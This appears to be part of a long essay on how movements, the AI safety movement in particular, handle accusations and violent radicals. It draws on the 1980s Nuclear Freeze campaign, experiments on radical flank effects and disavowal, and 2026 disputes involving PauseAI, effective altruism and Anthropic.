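The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign had far more supporters than either group. It grew from a "Call" that Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, published with several peace groups in April 1980. The Call asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign's organisers worked hard to look mainstream. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, they turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. Observers estimated that 500,000 to nearly a million people marched for disarmament in New York on 12 June 1982.

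That autumn President Reagan alleged that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of a freeze. In November he told reporters there was "no question about foreign agents" who had helped "instigate" and create the movement. He relied heavily on two *Reader's Digest* articles. One of them, Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, presented "nuclear freeze" as the name of a Soviet campaign.

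Forsberg answered the magazine's specific allegations one at a time in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*:

- The magazine had stressed that the campaign's founding conference came a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech. Forsberg replied that her "Call" had appeared almost a year before the speech.
- Two Soviet citizens had attended the conference. They had come to speak in public about how Moscow might respond, and were unenthusiastic.
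- A Quaker organiser had gone to the first meeting of the pro-Soviet US Peace Council. He stayed two hours, Forsberg said, to make sure his organisation was not involved.

She also noticed that Reagan's wording was slippery, since evidence that the Soviets had tried to infiltrate the campaign would not show that they had succeeded.

FBI officials had already drawn that distinction. Edward O'Malley, a senior counterintelligence official, had testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July that KGB officers were telling their contacts to help plan demonstrations, and that the US Peace Council had helped to organise the June march. He did not credit the council with the large turnout. According to Time's *The KGB*, he also said that the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly".

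In January 1983 the national security adviser, William Clark, sent Reagan two pages of O'Malley's testimony that he said "directly supports your statement". The memo, in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), includes the passage on turnout but omits the remark about manipulation. In a note on the president's next press conference (*Presidential Press Conference*, 1983), Kenneth deGraffenreid, the aide who prepared the memo, advised against Reagan saying more on the subject but attached a talking point in case he did.

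The FBI's full report came out in March 1983. Its agents did not believe that the Soviets "directly control or manipulate" the movement or had achieved a dominant role. But they found that the KGB had collected biographical details on activists to see who might be open to recruitment, and that the US Peace Council had played "an important role" in planning the June march, according to The Michigan Daily (1983). Representative Edward Boland, the Democrat who had requested the report, had already declared there was no evidence of Soviet direction. C. W. Young, the Republican who released it, wanted Americans to learn about Soviet tactics. Both could find support in the report, but it did not support Reagan's claim that foreign agents had helped to create the movement.

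The accusation did little visible harm to public support for a freeze. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 in which support averaged 72%, almost the same as in 1982. Those polls measured support for the policy, so they cannot show whether people thought worse of the campaigners.

In August 1982 the House voted, by a margin of two, to replace a freeze resolution with wording closer to Reagan's. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The Democrats' gain of 26 seats in between is a better explanation for the change than the rebuttal and the FBI report, though these may have given nervous members some political protection. The victory was also limited. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the resolution was non-binding, and that Reagan's supporters had won an amendment, by 221 to 203, that would cancel a freeze if arms reductions did not follow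 in time. The Senate rejected a similar resolution.

Historians disagree about how much the campaign achieved. Wittner believes it pushed Reagan towards the arms agreements of the late 1980s. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks this view gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before the 1984 election. Neither historian blames the movement's decline on the accusation that the Soviets controlled it. Peterson shows that the White House put much of its effort into winning over the campaign's religious supporters with other issues, such as abortion and school prayer. *The Other Eighties*, a history from Macmillan, suggests that the campaign's moderation limited its power.

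### What each method cost, and how far the cases apply to AI safety

Of the three approaches, expelling people for their beliefs achieved the least relative to the harm it did. SANE had to judge beliefs it could not observe, and its accusers could always say that it had missed somebody. Clamshell's rules took five hours of each recruit's time and could not hold the alliance together, but they covered conduct that anyone could see, such as cutting a fence. Open rebuttal did the least harm, since the Freeze campaign did not have to expel anyone. It worked as well as it did because Forsberg could prove the dates she cited, and because the FBI, which had no reason to favour her, reached much the same conclusion.

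The Freeze campaign was also protected by its size, which AI safety could not count on. Voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held them in 1982, and more than 2.3 million people signed the petitions. Reagan had to keep saying that most supporters were sincere because he needed many of their votes. Far fewer people have joined AI safety groups, so an opponent can call the members a cult without insulting many voters or their neighbours.

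The Cold War accusations also had some factual basis. O'Malley testified that the KGB secretly sent money to the American Communist Party, whose members led the US Peace Council, so investigators had a real organisation to look for. The claims made in 2026 that China directs opposition to AI need the same kind of evidence, and showing that China tried to exploit the opposition would not be enough to show that China controls it.

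Abrams had organised a rally and the Boston activists wanted to use bolt cutters, but none of the three campaigns had to disown a man accused of attempted murder. Clamshell's method is the easiest for an AI group to copy, but it only reaches people who turn up, and Daniel Moreno-Gama never attended a PauseAI event. A rule that only trained volunteers count as PauseAI activists would at least have given reporters something more reliable to check than his Discord tags.

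## Experiments and panel surveys: do radicals harm moderates, and does disavowal help?

We can't know what SANE would have achieved if it had kept Henry Abrams in 1960, but experimenters can answer a smaller version of the question. They write versions of a story about protesters that differ in one detail, show each version to a randomly chosen group, and ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers comes from that detail. Since 2022, several teams have used this method to look for a radical flank effect, mostly with stories about climate protest.

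### A small gain for moderates

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and rated it, then did the same for a second group, whose description was the same for everyone. In the first experiment, this second group held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on factory farms. The first group wanted either better conditions for farm animals or a complete end to eating them. Some participants read that it held marches, and others read that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes called for violence against farmers. The second experiment was about climate groups, and the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

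In the animal experiment, a group's radical aim reduced its support about twice as much as radical tactics did, but only radical tactics raised support for the moderate group. The researchers suspect that people trust actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good. If the same is true of AI, Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown should do little to change how the public sees a cautious policy institute, but a blockade might.

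In the climate experiment, support for the moderates averaged 73.15 on a 100-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics, and 69.31 among the rest. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The result is an effect size called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{73.15 - 69.31}{27.8} \approx 0.14$$

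The effect in the animal experiment, measured on a different scale, was also 0.14, which is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. An experiment needs about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, so finding no effect in a study of a few hundred people is weak evidence against it.

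The design may also favour contrast over assimilation. Participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the comparison obvious. Simpson and colleagues accept that after a longer gap, people might judge the moderates partly by their impression of the radicals. The groups also had different names, and nobody told participants that they were really one organisation. If opponents persuaded the public that they were, the researchers would expect the moderates to benefit less, or even be harmed.

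### Attempts to find the effect again

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The British participants read a made-up article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. In one version, both groups were peaceful. In another, the smaller group harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. The peaceful group gained support when it appeared beside the violent one.

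In the American study, which was about fracking, the main effect was instead on the radicals, who lost support when they appeared beside a peaceful group rather than another violent one. People who already sympathised with the cause also reacted more strongly to the tactics. Both results involve contrast, but only the British one would help a moderate group.

The British gain was large, from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale (an effect size of 0.50). Kane (2025) reports those figures in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, and tried to repeat the study with 127 Americans but found an effect of only 0.03. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so the replication is evidence against an effect as large as 0.50 but is compatible with Simpson's 0.14. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the British ones, which might explain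 part of the difference.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a 2025 preprint by Fuller and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Participants either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions did not raise support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided people evenly, each comparison with the control group involved about 3,200 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 nearly every time. This null result is therefore much harder to dismiss than Kane's.

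In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) asked 1,698 people in Germany about real organisations. Participants read about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry or blocked the street next to it. In a third version, drivers also attacked the activists. None of this changed how participants felt about Fridays for Future. The volunteers were mostly men and leaned left, but the result was much the same among the centre-right voters and car users in the sample. Germans had been reading about road blockades for more than a year, so one more article may not have been enough to change their minds about a group they already knew.

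### What happened during real campaigns

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, a protest research group, knew the dates in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate and long-established group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

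That rise proves little by itself, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time. Social Change Lab's better evidence is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Their support for climate policies did not increase, though one might expect it to have done so if the summit were responsible.

But the researchers didn't randomly assign who heard about the blockade, so people who followed the news more closely that week could have learned more about both groups. The first questionnaire also listed the two groups' names side by side, which may have sharpened the contrast between them. The team later published the study in *Nature Sustainability* with Brent Simpson as a co-author, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier experiments.

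Social Change Lab wrote up its results for effective altruists because many of them seemed to fear that disruptive groups would damage a cause's reputation. It added that the benefit of such groups may depend on the movement being large and having factions that the public can easily tell apart.

In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how favourable 2,376 German newspaper articles and 225,121 reader comments were to climate activists, and checked a sample of the ratings against human judgement. They found no reliable change in how articles treated Fridays for Future after the Last Generation began blocking roads in January 2022.

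Over shorter periods they did find effects, which differed between the readers of two newspapers. For every ten articles about the Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% on the website of the left-leaning *Die Zeit* and fell by 5% on that of the right-leaning *Die Welt*. This fits Bless and Schwarz's warning about people who are already hostile. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, so the average reader probably reacted less. Still, a survey that reports only the average could miss opposite effects that cancel out.

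The gain on the left did not build up over time. As coverage of the Last Generation accumulated, commenters at *Die Zeit* warmed to Fridays for Future only about half as fast as when the coverage was about Fridays for Future itself.

### Whether the cause loses support

Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, in which 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. In both countries, people thought the disruptive activists were less moral and supported them less. But the British participants who read about the blockade were more worried about climate change, and more willing to do something about it, than those who read about the rally. The opposite could also happen, with a moderate group gaining from radicals while the policies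 it wants become less popular.

Joly and colleagues similarly found that blocking the street lowered approval of the protesters' actions from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale but did not change support for their demands.

In the French experiment, however, Fuller and colleagues found that extreme actions made people less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and that more extreme actions had larger effects. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Somebody can become more worried about the climate and yet less willing to support a tax that activists are demanding. On policy, the French result deserves more weight than Nylund's because it comes from a far larger sample. AI safety groups mostly want specific laws, so a public that worried more but supported those laws less would be a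 poor outcome for them.

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaire answers, but *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) measured donations of real money. In the study, 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. Each then read one report about climate activists and decided how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity. The reports varied in whether the activists' tactics were moderate or radical and whether the coverage was neutral or hostile.

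People gave 22.85% of what they had earned after a neutral report and 20.22% after a hostile one, a difference of about five pence for somebody who had earned the full £2. This difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.052$). The activists' tactics had even less effect on how much people gave, although people rated the radical activists as much less acceptable and less effective.

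This experiment is closer to ordinary news reading than Simpson's is, because most people see one report about one protest, with no moderate group for comparison. It suggests that a single hostile article does little damage to a cause. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a label that readers see every week for three years. Also, the money went to a charity unconnected with the activists.

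### The Austrian test of disavowal

The moderates did not respond to the radicals in any of these experiments. *They're going too far*, a preprint from Austria, tests what happens when they do. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They adapted Simpson's climate groups for Austria and recruited 1,407 non-activist adults, with quotas for age, gender and region.

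Participants read about two groups, KlimaJetzt ("ClimateNow") and KlimaAlarm ("ClimateAlert"). KlimaJetzt used either moderate or radical tactics. KlimaAlarm was always moderate, but it either endorsed what KlimaJetzt had done or distanced itself from it. The table shows the average support for KlimaAlarm in each of the four combinations. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8.

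| What KlimaAlarm did | KlimaJetzt used moderate tactics | KlimaJetzt used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed KlimaJetzt | 3.84 | 3.96 |
| Distanced itself | 3.72 | 4.60 |

When KlimaAlarm endorsed the other group, it gained almost nothing from that group's radicalism (the effect size was 0.07, which could easily be chance). When it distanced itself, the effect size was 0.48, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found for moderates who did not comment on the radicals. People also saw the group that had rejected radical tactics as warmer and more competent, and were more willing to act on its behalf.

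The researchers propose that distancing made KlimaAlarm look less radical, so people identified with it more and therefore supported it more. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers measured how strongly people identified with the group and did not vary it, so some people may have identified with KlimaAlarm because they already supported it.

Moderate groups usually cannot control whether radicals exist, only how they respond to them, so the useful comparison for them is between the two figures in the right-hand column. Distancing raised support from 3.96 to 4.60, an effect size of about 0.35. This is a substantial gain from a public statement, and it is the best experimental evidence that disavowal helps.

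The left-hand column shows that KlimaAlarm gained no support by distancing itself from a group that had done nothing radical, and people rated it as less warm (4.05, against 4.43 when it endorsed the group). People seem to have approved when KlimaAlarm rejected radical tactics, but not when it snubbed peaceful colleagues. An AI policy institute that condemns a firebombing is rejecting radical tactics, while one that publicly denounces PauseAI for holding lawful protests is closer to snubbing peaceful colleagues.

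The experiment had no version in which KlimaAlarm said nothing. It shows that distancing works better than endorsement, but not whether endorsement did harm, distancing did good, or both. Michael McCloskey of the Sierra Club, who refused to disavow saboteurs but did not endorse them either, fits neither row of the table. The table also leaves out the choice that AI safety groups faced in April 2026. No known group was tempted to praise the attack on Altman's home, so they were choosing between condemning it and keeping quiet.

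The moderates in Simpson's study, who kept quiet, gained 0.14, which is between the Austrian figures for endorsement and distancing. This suggests that silence is better than endorsement and worse than disavowal, but the comparison is rough because the countries and questionnaires differ.

The researchers preregistered the prediction that the value of distancing would depend on the other group's tactics, and the data strongly support it. They added the separate comparisons behind the figures of 0.07 and 0.48 afterwards. This is a fairly mild weakness, because those comparisons follow directly from the prediction.

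Participants also had no reason to doubt KlimaAlarm's sincerity. Nothing suggested that the two groups had once protested together, as PauseAI US and Sam Kirchner had, or shared a donor or a chat server. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a disavowal still works when a group has to admit such a tie.

Everyone in the experiment had also already read about KlimaJetzt. Outside the laboratory, a group that announces "he was not one of ours" may be telling some people about a possible connection for the first time. That risk is small when the connection is already in the headlines, and larger when only a few critics have mentioned it.

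The Austrian result supports verbal disavowal, but it is not evidence for expelling people for their beliefs, as SANE did. KlimaAlarm expelled nobody and objected only to another group's actions.

### Disruption and violence against people

Most of the radicals in these studies damaged property or got in people's way. Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on radical flank effects in 2025, and the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarises their conclusions. They found that radicals usually change support for moderates, and that many studies report an increase. But when radicals use violence, they think "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely", with the backlash spreading to moderates. Moderates can benefit even from radicals the public dislikes, as long as people understand the radicals' concerns and do not think the radicals have crossed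 a moral line, for example by hurting someone.

People draw that line in different places. Hendrik Meyer, whose work on German climate coverage is discussed above, suspects that blocking cars in Germany may offend people as violence does elsewhere. The review's finding that radicals seldom leave moderates unaffected also calls for some caution, because null results are often hard to publish and the French, German and American experiments above all found no benefit or harm to moderates.

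Evidence from real violence is mixed but mostly discouraging. Dasch and colleagues cite one study in which a Green party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and another in which an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for an anti-austerity movement. In a third, violent protests against racism led more white Americans to vote Republican. However, a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests found that, among conservatives, living near a mixture of peaceful and violent protest predicted more support for the protesters' main policy goals.

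The experiments do not fit the review's distinction neatly. The moderates in Dasch's British study gained support beside a group whose demonstration had injured a guard, and Simpson's climate moderates gained support beside people who threw stones at occupied company cars, or at least at cars belonging to staff. But the guard was imaginary and the injury minor, while the firebomb was thrown at the home of Sam Altman, whose name most readers know. None of the experiments tested the effect of an attempted murder. Anyone who cites them to argue that the attack made moderate AI groups look better is relying on evidence about much less serious acts, and the review gives a reason to expect the opposite.

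### What does not carry over to AI

These experiments are about climate change, farm animals, fracking and university catering, not AI. The biggest difference is probably how well known the groups are. About half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the M25 blockade, and 87% had heard of Just Stop Oil. People who know both groups can compare them, which is harder with a movement as little known as AI safety. Experimenters get around this by having every participant read a friendly paragraph introducing the moderates, but AI safety groups can't count on the public reading such an introduction.

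The radicals in the experiments were also organisations with their own names. Daniel Moreno-Gama was an individual, and the organisation named alongside him in the news was PauseAI, which wants to be the moderate in this comparison. For the contrast to work, readers would have to distinguish PauseAI from Moreno-Gama, and a shared label such as "doomer" makes that harder.

People can confuse lawful and unlawful protest even when no opponent encourages them to. Joly and colleagues had some participants read about a demonstration in a park, and 23% of them said afterwards that the activists had blocked a street. They had probably seen so many stories about road blockades that they filled in the detail themselves. Someone who knows of AI protesters mainly from reports of a firebombing could make the same kind of mistake about a picket outside an office.

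A disavowal can help only if people see it. If one in ten of the people who heard about the attack read the disavowal, and it had the full Austrian effect of 0.35 on those readers, the average gain across everyone who heard about the attack would be 0.035, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. A short condemnation that reporters will quote may therefore do more good than a long, careful statement on the group's own website, although reporters and investigators may need the long version to check the facts.

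All these studies measured the reactions of ordinary people. Legislators and large donors might care less about the label than the public does, because a legislator's staff can find out whether an attacker held any position in a group, and a donor may know the group's leaders personally. Or they might care more, because being seen with the group could hurt them.

An experiment about AI safety would begin with a news story about an attack on an AI executive. In different versions of the story, a named safety group would say nothing, condemn the attack, or condemn it and disclose that the attacker had used its chat server. Half of the participants would also see an opponent call the attacker and the group "doomers". Some would answer questions immediately and others a week later, when they might remember the attack but not the statement. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small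 as Simpson's, the researchers would need about 800 people for each version.

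## What people inside AI safety have done to draw the line

In the Austrian experiment, a moderate group could only endorse or reject another group's tactics. Real AI safety organisations have also moderated chat servers, stopped using an embarrassing name, kept away from protesters and sought new kinds of supporters. In November 2026, some of them tried to deny one of the world's most valuable AI companies any claim to the word "safe".

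### Condemning violence and watching the forums

People in AI safety condemned the attack on Altman's home almost immediately. The Austrian results suggest that this was wise, but a White House adviser still blamed "the doomers" within days. The condemnations also had little influence on people who enjoyed the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes admiring jokes from Reddit and Instagram, some posted under full legal names. It connects the jokes to anger at billionaires more than to fear of superintelligence. Few of these people were likely to read a policy institute's statement or feel bound by it.

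Condemnation is more convincing when a group has already given something up to act on it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production, to run its public engagement. Clips then surfaced of Sherman saying on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to the country's AI laboratories and "burn them down". According to Transformer, CAIS parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him and said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

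The talk of burning down laboratories that Weiss-Blatt reported, without naming a speaker, did come from at least one prominent campaigner. CAIS deserves some credit for acting quickly, though only after the clips were circulating. Sherman lost his job but now runs his own nonprofit, and Transformer reports that he still describes AI in "rather intense, hyperbolic terms".

Moderators have a harder job than spokespeople because they have to judge ambiguous words before anyone has committed a crime. Moreno-Gama reportedly used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on PauseAI's server, after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The name looks ominous now, but plenty of science fiction readers might choose it as a joke. PauseAI warned him once and banned him after the attack. It argues, correctly, that no organisation can predict or control everyone who joins a public server. A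 group can choose to close its server, which would make it harder for opponents to call a stranger a member. But its moderators would then miss worrying messages, and frightened newcomers would have one less place to hear an argument against violence.

### The taunt that believers should be violent

For years, people online have told those who fear extinction from AI that if they really believed it, they would be bombing AI companies. Some mean that the fear is fake, and others mean that people who have it are dangerous. Both groups assume that anyone who truly held the belief would turn to violence.

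After the attack on Altman's home, David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded the nonprofit Evitable, argued that terrorism would backfire. He said critics would use it to discredit the movement and governments would use it to justify crackdowns. Officials might also start treating AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. Krueger had earlier phoned AI companies himself to warn them about Sam Kirchner.

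The taunt depends on the size of the stakes, but the stakes alone can't tell anyone what to do. Suppose an attack changes the probability of extinction by $\Delta p$, and $N$ people are alive. The expected number of lives it saves is

$$-\Delta p \times N$$

With eight billion people alive, an attack that changed the risk of extinction by one in a million would save or lose 8,000 lives on average, depending on whether it lowered or raised the risk. Both numbers grow if more lives are at stake. If Krueger is right that violence makes regulation harder to win, then the more someone fears extinction, the stronger their reason to oppose violence.

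The weakness of this reply is that it rests on a forecast. Someone convinced that a particular attack would work has no reason left to hold back, and a person who is ill or desperate may be easy to convince. A movement that opposes violence only on strategic grounds is therefore vulnerable to its cleverest or most unstable member. It also needs the plainer rule that its members do not murder people, whatever they think a murder would achieve. Brennan gives rationalists similar advice about acts that nobody should commit.

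Krueger suspects that movements usually turn violent after someone has used violence against them, but he admits that abortion clinic bombings are a counterexample. The bombers thought they were preventing murder, which shows that sincere belief can lead to violence, as the taunt implies. But millions of people who also regard abortion as murder have never attacked a clinic, and it would be wrong to say that they don't mean it.

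People who make the taunt often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, in which he argued that governments should enforce limits on AI, by force if necessary. Krueger replies that this is an appeal to the state, which backs most laws with force. Someone can consistently want the police to close a dangerous factory and oppose burning it down.

Krueger also called it a double standard to blame people who warn about AI for a stranger's violence, since nobody treats most political causes that way. He is right that the blame is often unfair, but AI safety is not the first movement to receive it. Ron Arnold and his allies spent years blaming the Sierra Club for other people's violence. Krueger was less convincing when he wrote that AI's unacceptable risks were "simply a fact" and not an ideology. A commenter pointed out that people with dangerous ideologies also think their core beliefs are facts.

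### Dropping the name of effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried gave effective altruists their strongest reason to avoid calling themselves that. He had put more than $130 million into the movement in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The fund's team, including William MacAskill, resigned together when FTX collapsed that November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven fraud charges a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A critic's 2024 account of the scandal is titled *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch: From Global Poverty To AI Doomerism*. Critics could use Bankman-Fried's crimes against anyone whose work the movement had funded, even though the crimes had nothing to do with AI.

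Many people with obvious ties to effective altruism (EA) now call themselves "EA-adjacent" or say they don't use labels. *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes much of this to fear left over from the FTX scandal, but its commenters offered other reasons. One had left years earlier, feeling betrayed by EA's leaders. Another thought people at Anthropic disagreed with effective altruists who doubt that anyone should be trying to build AGI. A third said that many people in Britain had avoided the label before 2020. So a person who rejects the label may be protecting their reputation or may sincerely not identify with EA.

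A careless denial backfired on Anthropic in 2025, when its president, Daniela Amodei, told *WIRED* that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and that it seemed "a bit of an outdated term". Most of the mockery came from effective altruists. They pointed out that her husband had co-founded the largest effective altruism (EA) foundation, that her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign EA's best-known giving pledge, and that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on a trust with power over Anthropic's board. An Anthropic employee wrote that he and many of his colleagues were effective altruists and that the quotes were misleading. Amodei could have answered candidly in one sentence, but her evasive answer led critics to compile a list of ties to EA, and the memo that circulated in the White House the next year covered some of the same ground.

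Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the same month David Sacks wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", but its leaders had been debating a new name since February. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives sensible reasons for the change. The foundation now works with many donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, people confused it with other organisations, and "Open" no longer fitted because it had stopped publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert. The piece does not mention effective altruism, although the foundation still looks for causes that are "important, neglected, and tractable", the criteria effective altruists have always used.

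If the foundation did hope to escape the old label, it failed. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors, still connected the foundation's founders to effective altruism in 2026. The site also noted that the renaming announcement had left out a new nonprofit that Tuna formed at the end of 2024, which gave critics something else to ask about. Opponents still found the old label useful. In September 2026, ten months after the largest EA funder changed its name, the Pentagon made "effective altruism" the enemy in its slogan.

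MacAskill himself now argues against this kind of caution. In an October 2025 essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he writes that some people expect the movement to fade away as AI safety grows. He wants effective altruists to give up their "PR mentality" and work openly on the transition to a world with AGI. In *Variously Effective Altruism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him about the PR mentality, but thinks the brand is already "toxic" and that effective altruists had damaged it long before FTX, partly by making people feel guilty for not joining.

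### Refusing a mass movement, or building one

Some insiders would rather prevent embarrassing associations than disown them later. Leicht makes the fullest case for this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), arguing that popular campaigning could ruin AI safety's two advantages: officials' respect for its experts and the public's existing support for regulating AI.

The experts would suffer because most people know almost nothing about AI safety and would judge it by whatever protest they saw on the news. Opponents would seize on every misstep. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He doubts the public would, because the same donors are likely to pay for both the protests and the policy institutes.

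Public support could suffer because it would start to look bought. Leicht thinks the Senate struck down the measure against state AI laws in July 2025 because senators believed the opposition to it was genuine. If EA donors had spent the previous year organising that opposition, the measure's supporters could have dismissed the angry phone calls as a paid campaign. He adds that PauseAI took part, but its contribution was tiny compared with Steve Bannon's.

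He also expects a movement to get stuck on outdated demands. Two years earlier it might have rallied around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or limits on any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and he considers both unworkable now. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, so supporters may treat each change of policy as a betrayal. He would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, which combined youth activism with a campaign against sexual images of children.

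Events have supported part of this argument. Trump's allies asked whether Humans First was astroturf, and commentators linked PauseAI to a firebomber. But Leicht's own example of lasting damage is Bankman-Fried, who was a donor, not a protester. The backlash of September 2026 also fell mainly on insiders. Johnston found attacks on METR, which does not organise marches, and the White House memo was about Amodei. Staying away from protests would have spared the experts only one source of embarrassment.

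PauseAI argues that without lawful protest, frightened people would act alone. Transformer offers some better evidence for this than the Altman case does. It notes that climate campaigners warned the public about existential stakes for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the Earth Liberation Front did burn buildings, and few climate leaders said that a handful of named companies might kill everyone within ten years.

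Transformer's main argument for having ordinary members is that they bring political power. Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI law, and that whoever turns up with organised voters will shape it. AI safety is weak by that standard. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with placards such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Leicht told the magazine that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it.

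Many insiders have turned to public outreach. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. An eight-week fellowship now trains online video makers to talk about AI risk. In its newsletter issue *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, CAIS promoted an open letter on "pro-human" values and advertised for a Head of Public Engagement, much the same job that Sherman had lost.

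If the AI safety movement were ten times larger and its rate of violence stayed the same, it would probably have about ten times as many attackers, which is a real drawback. But each attacker would be a less plausible representative of the movement, and more voters would know a member who was nothing like him.

Transformer reported in late 2025 that PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI if they support its proposals, and tries to keep the issue nonpartisan. A group like that can say what it stands for without testing anyone's beliefs about extinction, and so avoid SANE's mistake of testing people's beliefs about communism.

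### Calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS led an attempt to expel the company from the AI safety movement. Anthropic is much stronger than CAIS, whereas the groups and people above were mostly distancing themselves from someone weaker. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it races to build AI that improves itself. Its signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

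The organisers say they singled out Anthropic, though other companies are in the same race, because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This makes the statement a dispute about who belongs in AI safety as well as about danger. Some activists had long wanted that dispute. A year earlier, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that too many people in AI safety saw some AI companies as "good guys".

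The signers hold opposing views on AI. They include Soares and the heads of PauseAI, PauseAI US and the Future of Life Institute, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the ideas that Soares holds. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS (Constantin, 2026, *Not a safe AI company*). Sherman also signed, alongside Hendrycks, whose organisation had dropped him. CAIS evidently didn't want Sherman to speak for it but was willing to sign a statement with him, which is a more careful distinction than most people make when they apply the AI safety label.

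The breadth of the list makes it hard to dismiss the signers as a sect. It also limits what they can mean by "safe". Verdon and Soares can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical, but they could not agree on what an honest AI company should do next, and the statement includes no steps Anthropic could take to deserve the word "safe" again.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) sets out the charges in more detail. As Constantin summarises them, Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while selling it to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

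Amodei had answered similar charges a month earlier in a long reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints and summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's theory is a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises standards for the whole industry, and he believes this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including its support for California's AI safety law SB 53, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and its strict filters against help with biological weapons. He defended the weaker pause policy as necessary flexibility. He also admitted some mistakes and called harsh criticism of large companies healthy.

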